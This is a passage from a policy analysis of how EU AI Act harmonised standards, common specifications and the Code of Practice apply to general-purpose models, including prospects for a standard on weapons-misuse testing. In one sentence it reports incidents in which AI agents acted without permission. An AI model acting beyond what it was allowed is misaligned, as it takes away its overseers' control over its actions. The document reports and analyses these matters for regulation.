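The title of M/613 refers only to high-risk systems. It requests standards in ten areas, from risk management to conformity assessment, to support Articles 9 to 15, 17 and 43. It lists Chapters I, IV and IX as other parts of the Act for the drafters to consider in particular, but not Chapter V, which contains the duties of model providers. Its summary of Article 40 mentions high-risk systems but not models, although the article covers both.

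The European Parliament's research service reported on 21 October 2026 that the Commission had not yet issued a request for standards on general-purpose models. The Commission appears not to have issued one by early December either.

In July 2026, EU lawmakers added to the Commission's duties under Article 40. The amending regulation in the Official Journal of the European Union requires the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the high-risk rules and existing product-safety laws together. This might benefit a maker of medical devices but would not benefit a chatbot company, because the new text concerns Chapter III and the products listed in an annex to the Act.

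The high-risk request expires on 28 February 2027, a month before the date CEN-CENELEC's catalogue gives for publishing prEN 18228, so the Commission may have to extend the request.

As a fallback, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission adopt "common specifications" itself. These give the same presumption of conformity, so the Commission's FAQ is slightly too strong in describing the effect as "unique to harmonised standards". But the Commission may adopt common specifications only if it has already requested a standard and the request has failed, for instance because the standards bodies refused it or missed the deadline. The Commission has not requested a standard for general-purpose models, so it cannot adopt common specifications for them either.

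### The one citation so far

EN 18286, the quality management standard, has met the conditions for high-risk systems. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October through Commission Implementing Decision 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Companies therefore had to wait about three months after adoption before they could use the standard to gain a presumption of conformity.

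The standard covers how a provider organises its compliance. The table of contents of CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft includes management responsibility, staff competence, design and testing, suppliers, changes to AI systems, monitoring after release and reports of serious incidents. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as a clearer route to showing conformity with the Act, especially Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system.

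That helps only indirectly with misuse. Under Article 17, the quality system must include the risk management system that Article 9 requires. A software company could use EN 18286 to decide who is responsible for risk management and how to keep records, but it would still need another method for working out how a dishonest employer might misuse the company's hiring tool. In the October 2025 draft, the subclause on actions to address risks is about a page long.

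Article 40's wording raises a doubt even about this citation. Its first paragraph grants high-risk systems a presumption for the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III (Articles 8 to 15), but Article 17, which covers quality management, is in Section 3. On a literal reading, no standard can bring a presumption for quality management. Lawmakers do not seem to read it that way, because the paragraph they added in 2026 refers to a "presumption of conformity" with the requirements or obligations in both sections. A court would probably agree with them.

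Because the high-risk rules do not apply yet, EN 18286 only helps providers prepare for now.

A model provider could use EN 18286 voluntarily. The standard's clause on reporting serious incidents might help the chatbot company organise the reports that Article 55 requires. But following the standard would only be ordinary evidence of good practice, and the AI Office could decide how much weight to give it.

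### Why EN ISO/IEC 23894 brings no presumption

EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024 has the same prefix as EN 18286, but the Commission has not cited it. A standard's legal effect depends on citation, as the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explained in October 2024.

ISO/IEC 23894 would be hard to cite even if the Commission wanted to. CEN and CENELEC adopted the text five months before the final Act appeared in the Official Journal, so nobody could have written its clauses to match the Act's final requirements. The Commission's request allows European standards to draw on ISO and IEC texts only if they are compatible with the Act's purpose and approach, including its definitions. ISO/IEC 23894 is not compatible, because it measures risk against the organisation's own objectives.

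An authority would also struggle to judge whether a company was "in conformity" with ISO/IEC 23894 or TS 25568, because both are guidance. ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements, but the Commission has already chosen EN 18286 instead.

A chatbot company can still use any of the three standards to improve its work. A careful risk assessment written with the help of ISO/IEC 23894 may well persuade the AI Office, but using the standard gives the assessment no extra legal weight.

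### What the Code of Practice does

Following the Code of Practice does not give a model provider a presumption of conformity, though some law firms have said it does. The mistake is understandable because Article 55(2) deals with both codes and standards, and the European Parliament's researchers note that the Commission presents the Code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards.

Article 55(2) nevertheless uses the word "presumption" only for standards. EU lawmakers confirmed this reading in July 2026, in Recital 41 of the amending regulation, which states that codes of practice have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". This is consistent with the Commission's own account.

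The same regulation removed the Commission's power to approve a code through an implementing act, which is a formal binding decision. Under the new Article 56(6), as published in the Official Journal of the European Union, the Commission instead publishes its assessment of whether a code is adequate. Article 55(2) still refers to an "approved" code, but Recital 41 states that providers should be able to rely on codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate. The recital cites Article 54(2), evidently in error for Article 55(2).

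Signing the Code is still useful because the Commission has already endorsed it, so the chatbot company doesn't have to invent a complete method for assessing systemic risk and defend every part of it. Instead, the company has to show that it did what it promised. But a signatory that set a very lenient tier for biological misuse could not defend that choice just by pointing to its signature.

### Who must prove what

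The three routes in Article 55 compare as follows for a provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk.

| Route | What the provider has to show | Presumption for the AI Office to disprove | Available in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | That it carried out the Code's commitments and so met its duties | None | Yes |
| Harmonised standard | That it conformed to the standard | Yes, for the duties the standard covers | No |
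| Alternative adequate means | That its own method meets the duties, and how | None | Yes |

If the AI Office questioned the chatbot company's evidence on biological misuse, the company, as a signatory of the Code, could present its scenarios, its test with biology graduates and its reasons for accepting the risk. The Office could find the test too short or the reasons weak, and the company would have to answer those objections.

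A company on the third route would have the most freedom, but it would also have to prove the most. For example, it might have tested its model only with exam questions, and might argue that close monitoring of customers makes a study with volunteers unnecessary. It could be right, but with no agreed text to refer to, it would have to explain why its whole approach is adequate.

If a cited standard required a study with at least 80 volunteers, a company that had run one properly could present the results and the standard. The Office would then have to show that the company had still failed in its duty, perhaps because it had given the volunteers a much weaker version of the model.

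The difference is smaller in proceedings for a fine, because the Commission needs evidence of an infringement whichever route the provider has chosen. It matters most in ordinary supervision, when the Office is assessing whether a provider has done enough and the evidence could support either answer. The evidence on weapons misuse will often be this inconclusive, because the Office can't wait for an attack to show whether a provider's measures were adequate.

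A weak harmonised standard for models could be worse than none, because it would give a presumption of conformity to companies that had done little and might also displace the Code, on which providers may rely only until a harmonised standard is published. Article 55 does not specify whether "published" means publication by CEN and CENELEC or citation in the Official Journal. It also does not specify what happens to the Code if a standard covers only some duties. The sensible reading is that providers could keep using the Code for the other duties, because otherwise a narrow standard on cybersecurity would leave them with no agreed way to show that they had assessed misuse.

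### A hiring tool built on a general-purpose model

Suppose the software company builds its hiring tool on a model rented from a large developer, and the model is capable enough to count as having systemic risk. Under the Act, the software company is then responsible as the provider of the tool, a high-risk AI system, and the developer is responsible as the provider of the model.

| Duty | Who has it | Standard that could bring a presumption | Position in December 2026 |
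|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management (Article 17) | Software company | EN 18286 | Cited |
| Risk management, including misuse of the tool (Article 9) | Software company | prEN 18228 | Draft |
| Cybersecurity of the tool (Article 15) | Software company | prEN 18282 | Draft |
| Agreement on information and technical access (Article 25) | Both | None | No request |
| Documentation of the model (Article 53) | Developer | None | No request |
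| Systemic risk, including weapons misuse (Article 55) | Developer | None | No request |

prEN 18228 could one day cover the warehouse firm that uses the tool to reject older applicants. If the software company identified that misuse, removed the filter on school-leaving years and tested the result as the standard required, an authority would have to prove that it had not done enough under Article 9.

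A recruiter might type a question about making a toxic gas into the tool's search box. The software company might well foresee requests unrelated to hiring, since the box accepts any text. It could restrict the box to job-related searches, and prEN 18228 could cover its assessment of that risk. But the model's developer also has to assess the model's ability to answer such questions across every product built on it, and nothing the software company does can give the developer a presumption of conformity under Article 55.

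The developer's compliance does not cover the software company either. Even if the developer has signed the Code and thoroughly tested whether its model will help with weapons, the software company still has to show that its hiring tool resists age discrimination.

The two companies do need each other's information. The software company can't judge how easily a recruiter could prompt the tool to ignore a restriction unless it knows how the underlying model responds to such prompts. Article 25, as amended in 2026, therefore requires them to agree in writing on the necessary information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance. The article exempts suppliers of free and open-source components other than general-purpose models, so a developer that publishes its model for anyone to download also has this duty. It is unclear how such a developer could make agreements with thousands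 of companies it doesn't know, and M/613 does not request a standard on the subject.

If the model's developer also sold the hiring tool, the AI Office would generally supervise both, but the duties for each would remain separate. Even if the developer gained a presumption of conformity for its risk management of the tool, it would still have to prove to the AI Office that it had dealt with the model's systemic risks.

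An employer could also use a general chatbot, instead of a specialised tool, to rank applicants. This gives the chatbot a high-risk purpose, so the employer may become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties of Article 9. The chatbot company would normally have to help with documents and technical access, but the amended Article 25 releases it if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. The company could therefore leave a small employer to manage the risk without help by adding one sentence to its terms of use. The employer could rely on prEN 18228 once it is cited in the Official Journal, but few shops or warehouses are likely to know it exists.

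The software company may not need a presumption of conformity at first. Under the Act's transitional rules, a hiring tool on the market before 2 December 2027 can stay on sale without meeting the high-risk requirements unless its design changes significantly. A tool built on a general-purpose model may soon lose that exemption, because developers often replace their models, and moving the tool to a new one could well count as a significant change.

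## Could a European misuse standard for general-purpose models be written, and when?

European experts could write a standard on the misuse of general-purpose models, but it would probably have no legal effect before 2030. It could set out how a provider should investigate misuse and report the results. A limit on acceptable risk would be much harder to agree on, and test material about weapons would be hard to publish.

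### How long the high-risk standards have taken

The Commission's request for high-risk standards is the best guide to how long a standard for general-purpose models would take. Most of the dates below come from the European Parliament's timeline.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards, with a deadline of April 2025 |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the deadline |
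| June 2025 | The Commission updates the request and extends the deadline to August 2025 |
| August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the new deadline |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures |
| October 2026 | The Commission cites the first standard, EN 18286 |

The first citation came about 41 months after the request, and it was for quality management, which has had standards for decades.

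In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. In a reply to the European Ombudsman a year later, the European Commission said the main problems had been the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The level of detail would also be an immediate problem for a misuse standard, because a vague duty to consider misuse achieves little.

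In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the work. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also decided to skip the final vote on a standard if its enquiry went well, and to deal with any comments in the next version. Several key people involved opposed the change, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025).

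This shortcut would be risky for a standard on weapons misuse. If a biologist pointed out during the enquiry that a test missed the hardest laboratory step, the correction might have to wait for the next version. Providers could meanwhile use the faulty test to gain a presumption of conformity.

The emergency measures were meant to deliver the standards by the end of 2026, but prEN 18228 is now due in March 2027. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reported that CEN and CENELEC expected to finish several other standards only by April 2027.

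### The decision to test the Code first

The Commission wants to see how the Code of Practice works before it starts on standards for models, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, published by the news service MLex. Bertuzzi warned that companies could lack legal certainty until at least 2030.

The record on high-risk systems supports that estimate. The table below shows when the Commission might cite a misuse standard, depending on when it requests one. The slower pace is based on the assumption that the Commission will cite prEN 18228 in late July 2027, 50 months after the original request.

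| Date of request | Citation at the pace of EN 18286 | Citation at the pace of prEN 18228 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | May 2030 | February 2031 |
| August 2027, a year after enforcement began | January 2031 | October 2031 |
| August 2028 | January 2032 | October 2032 |

A model standard could move faster than this. JTC 21 now has experience with the AI Act, and its experts could start from the Code. The law is also finished, which it was not in 2023.

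Waiting to write the standard has some advantages. The AI Act's rules on models have been enforceable only since August 2026, and the Commission is still learning how providers use the voluntary Code to meet them. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had and how they changed their risk assessments afterwards. The best-known incidents involved AI agents that acted without permission, but the answers may also show how well the companies' risk assessments work in general.

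How much the Commission learns depends on whether it can check what providers tell it. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups and their supporters object that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. If a provider reports that its chatbot gives a biologist little help, and nobody repeats the test, the Commission will learn little about the test's quality from a year of experience with the Code.

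Bertuzzi describes the companies' position as "legal limbo", which is a little strong, since they can already rely on a code the Commission has endorsed. The delay arguably harms the public more than the companies, because each provider meanwhile decides for itself how much help with a weapon is acceptable.

Preparatory work may begin before any request. SC 42's draft on generative AI, TS 25568, could supply some material on malicious use. Outsiders may not hear of other early work. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) states that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers questions to the national standards bodies.

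### Test methods that are still experimental

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems refer to the "generally acknowledged" state of the art. Standards writers like this approach because they are supposed to record what works, and under prEN 18228 the state of the art need not include experimental research. But the best tests for weapons misuse are largely experimental. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, published in February 2026 by researchers from Oxford, MIT, Stanford and elsewhere, shows that specialists still regard parts of the field as unsettled.

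Under the checklist that the European Commission uses to assess finished standards, tests should be reproducible. This is difficult to achieve with an uplift study. The earlier example compared 40 biology graduates who had a chatbot with 40 who did not. Two laboratories could run that study from the same instructions and still get quite different results.

Suppose half of all such graduates would succeed with the chatbot's help. In a group of 40, between 14 and 26 (35 to 65 per cent) would succeed about 96 per cent of the time. One laboratory could therefore report 15 successes and another 25 for the same model. With 400 graduates, the range would narrow to 45 to 55 per cent (180 to 220 successes), but few companies could recruit that many for every new model.

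A standard could deal with this by fixing the procedure and requiring the company to report the range of plausible results and act on the worse end of that range. This would be reproducible in a useful sense, because another laboratory could repeat the procedure and check the calculation.

New test methods would still appear faster than the standard could be revised. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) reports that ISO reviews its standards every five years and that IEC's review periods range from 3 to 12 years. A company may release many models in five years. If the standard named only question sets and volunteer studies, a provider could keep its presumption of conformity while ignoring a better test that everyone else had adopted.

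The committee could instead describe what a test must measure and leave the choice of test open. It might require a company to measure how much the model adds to what a trained person could already do, and to justify the method it used. That wording would last longer, but it would make it easier for the company to choose a weak test.

### Weapons scenarios in a public document

A detailed account of where most attempts to make a particular weapon fail would help the wrong reader, and anyone can buy a standard.

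The committee could publish the method and put the detailed scenarios in a confidential annex, available only to providers and the AI Office, but the annex would risk becoming public as soon as it gained legal effect. The Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that an overriding public interest justified disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The European Commission concludes that it must disclose such standards once it has cited them.

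The judges weighed disclosure against commercial interests, so a court might accept secrecy more readily for reasons of public security. Even then, it would be odd to give a company a legal advantage for following rules that the public cannot read. If the Commission left the annex out of the citation, the annex could stay secret, but following it would give a company no presumption of conformity.

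It would be better to publish the rules and keep only the test tasks secret. The standard could define the actor, such as a trained biologist with 50,000 euros, and specify how long testers must try and what they must report. The AI Office or another public body could hold the tasks. Keeping them secret would also stop companies from training their models to pass them.

Reports need similar treatment. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards commit companies to disclosing results such as risk assessments and set clear rules for what they may redact. A company could then publish that its chatbot increased the success rate fivefold while withholding which laboratory problem the chatbot had solved. At present, the developers whose policies Ziosi and colleagues examined largely decide for themselves how much to disclose.

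### Who sits on the committee

To write such a standard, JTC 21 would need people who understand biology, chemistry and offensive cybersecurity as well as AI. Outsiders cannot check how many it has, because the committee's online platform gives no affiliation for each expert except the national standards body that appointed them.

The Commission has seven observers of its own in JTC 21, all from its digital department, according to its reply to the Ombudsman. Five work in the AI Office's unit for regulation and compliance, one in the unit for cybersecurity and digital privacy, and one on coordinating digital standards. They advise on whether a draft fits the law but do not write the texts. For a standard on biological misuse, the Commission would need to add people with other backgrounds.

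Government bodies that test AI models could supply some of this knowledge. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) suggests that these institutes might play an important role in setting standards. By August 2024, the UK, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Canada had each set one up, and many people regarded the EU's AI Office as a similar body. British experts could join JTC 21 through their national standards body, which is a member of CEN and CENELEC. Experts from the other four countries would have to contribute less directly, for instance through SC 42.

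Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the committee. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and ensure that consultants disclosed their clients.

The European Commission replied in February 2026 that it held no official statistics on this. It cited a March 2025 questionnaire by JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, chairs the working group responsible for the risk-management draft. The consumer association ANEC has experts in every working group.

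Both sides could be right. Large technology companies can be over-represented without forming a majority, and an "independent" participant may be a consultant with a technology company as a client. Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence, because a company can pay an engineer to attend every meeting and write most of the text. The EU does fund some of the other participants. ETUC, the trade union confederation, receives an average of 366,000 euros a year, but this covers its standards work on all subjects.

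In a reply that the Commission attached to its own, CEN and CENELEC pointed out that anyone interested can comment on a finished draft during the public enquiry. They said they had done more than usual to inform people about the AI standards, through a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. But their rules restrict working documents to the organisations that take part, so a biosecurity expert outside the committee would not see a misuse clause until the enquiry.

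### The Ombudsman's decision

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not fully satisfied with these answers. In her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she wrote that important issues remained, especially public access to agendas, minutes and the list of participants. She noted that the Court's ruling covered finished standards and did not settle whether the public also had a right to see drafting papers.

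Anjinho closed her inquiry on 25 November, finding no maladministration, and announced the result two days later. The summary of the decision, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), accepts that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it meaningfully reviews standards before approving them. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the drafting more transparent, and made a series of suggestions.

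The decision leaves drafting largely unchanged, since the Commission does not have to follow the suggestions. A list of experts' employers would be especially useful for a misuse standard because, without revealing how to make a weapon, it would let readers see whether the people proposing a lenient test worked for a company that had to pass it.

### Drafting by consensus with the companies it would regulate

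Companies that build the most capable models know a great deal about testing them, and the European Commission considers industry's role in standard-setting "central". The Commission refused to apply the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21, because those rules would exclude companies that provide AI systems. This objection is reasonable, since a committee without anyone who had tested a large model for weapons misuse would write a poor standard.

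But a standard needs consensus, which generally means that no important group keeps opposing it. Suppose the committee discusses how much a model may increase a trained person's chance of making a weapon. Biosecurity experts propose a twofold limit, and one developer, whose model increases the chance fivefold, insists on a tenfold limit. The two sides could settle on "an appropriate limit", which the developer's current model would pass.

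The small number of developers makes this worse. Hundreds of companies sell hiring tools, so no single company can speak for that industry, but the few providers of models with systemic risk have many of the specialists and most of the unpublished evidence. If two or three of them said a test was impractical, few other participants could contradict them.

At a hearing in March, Alejandro Moledo del Río of the European Disability Forum argued that an accountable body with balanced representation should write harmonised standards instead of the standards bodies, according to highlights published by the EU's Economic and Social Committee (EESC, 2026). Such a body could settle a dispute over a limit by a vote. But setting it up would take years, and it would still have to get much of its evidence from the developers.

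### Turning the Code into a standard

The Code's safety chapter already covers all six elements of a misuse pathway, so it is the most promising starting point for a standard. JTC 21 could keep the chapter's four named risks, scenarios and tests, and add rules where the Code is too loose.

Ziosi and colleagues give a good idea of what to add. They compared the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk-management standards. The companies' policies set concrete thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but often did not explain why those thresholds were chosen or how test results translated into the likelihood and severity of harm. The standards required this reasoning, but were abstract and not designed for general-purpose models.

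They recommend combining the two. A future standard would require a company to justify its thresholds, link them to likelihood and severity, and decide in advance what it would do at each level, such as strengthening safeguards or withholding the model. A company that measured only the risk its model adds would have to define the baseline, which would show whether it had included a rival's equally dangerous chatbot.

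Outsiders can check rules of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses companies' policies against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in fields such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The weights are a matter of judgement, but a standards committee could start from the criteria.

The Code would need considerable rewriting to pass the European Commission's checklist for harmonised standards. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, but the Code lets each provider set its own risk tiers. The checklist also favours requirements on the product over requirements on a company's competence or resources, but the Code has a commitment on responsibilities and resources within the company. This second conflict is probably manageable, since the Commission has cited EN 18286, which is mostly about how a company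 organises itself.

The European Commission is already making parts of the Code more precise. A report it published in October interprets the commitment on responsibilities, compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries and provides a detailed checklist for one of the commitment's three measures. Similar guidance on risk modelling or uplift studies would give JTC 21 text it could adapt, and providers could use the guidance in the meantime.

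### Common specifications and the October 2026 reform

If JTC 21 could not agree, the Commission could write common specifications itself, though the present Act allows this only after a request for a standard has failed. The Commission would not need the companies' consent, so it could set a numerical limit on how much help a model may give with a weapon. It would still have to publish the rules and would need its own experts to defend the limit.

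The Commission told the Ombudsman in February that it had no plans for common specifications, even for the late high-risk standards, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. CADE reported that the Commission was preparing non-binding guidelines instead. In *Common Specifications*, Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) recommends using them only in well-defined exceptional cases, with clearer safeguards for transparency and inclusiveness. A weapons limit could well qualify as exceptional, but if a small group of officials drafted it in private, it would draw the same complaints as JTC 21 does now.

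The Commission's proposal of 6 October 2026 to reform standard-setting would help in some respects. The Brussels Times reports that the proposal aims to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four, clarify when the Commission can use common specifications, and let other standards organisations contribute. It would also allow wider use of technical specifications from outside the official bodies. Smaller companies would get more representation, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). OpenForum Europe, which lobbies for open-source software, welcomed the proposal. Adach's article for the group also lists a Chief Standardisation Officer, a centre of excellence and new transparency requirements.

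The reform may save little time for AI standards. EN 18286 took less than three and a half years from request to citation, which is already below the new target, although the Commission may count the average from a different starting point. Accepting outside specifications could save more time if specialists had already written a good one. If the developers had written it, the reform would increase their influence. The European Parliament and the Council must still agree on the proposal before any of it applies.

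The Commission could gain more time by soon asking JTC 21 for a narrow standard on how to describe a misuse pathway, compare the help a model gives with the help available from other sources, and report the result. It could leave the limits on acceptable risk until it has more experience with the Code. If the Commission made the request in early 2027 and the work went as fast as it did for EN 18286, it could cite the standard in mid-2030.
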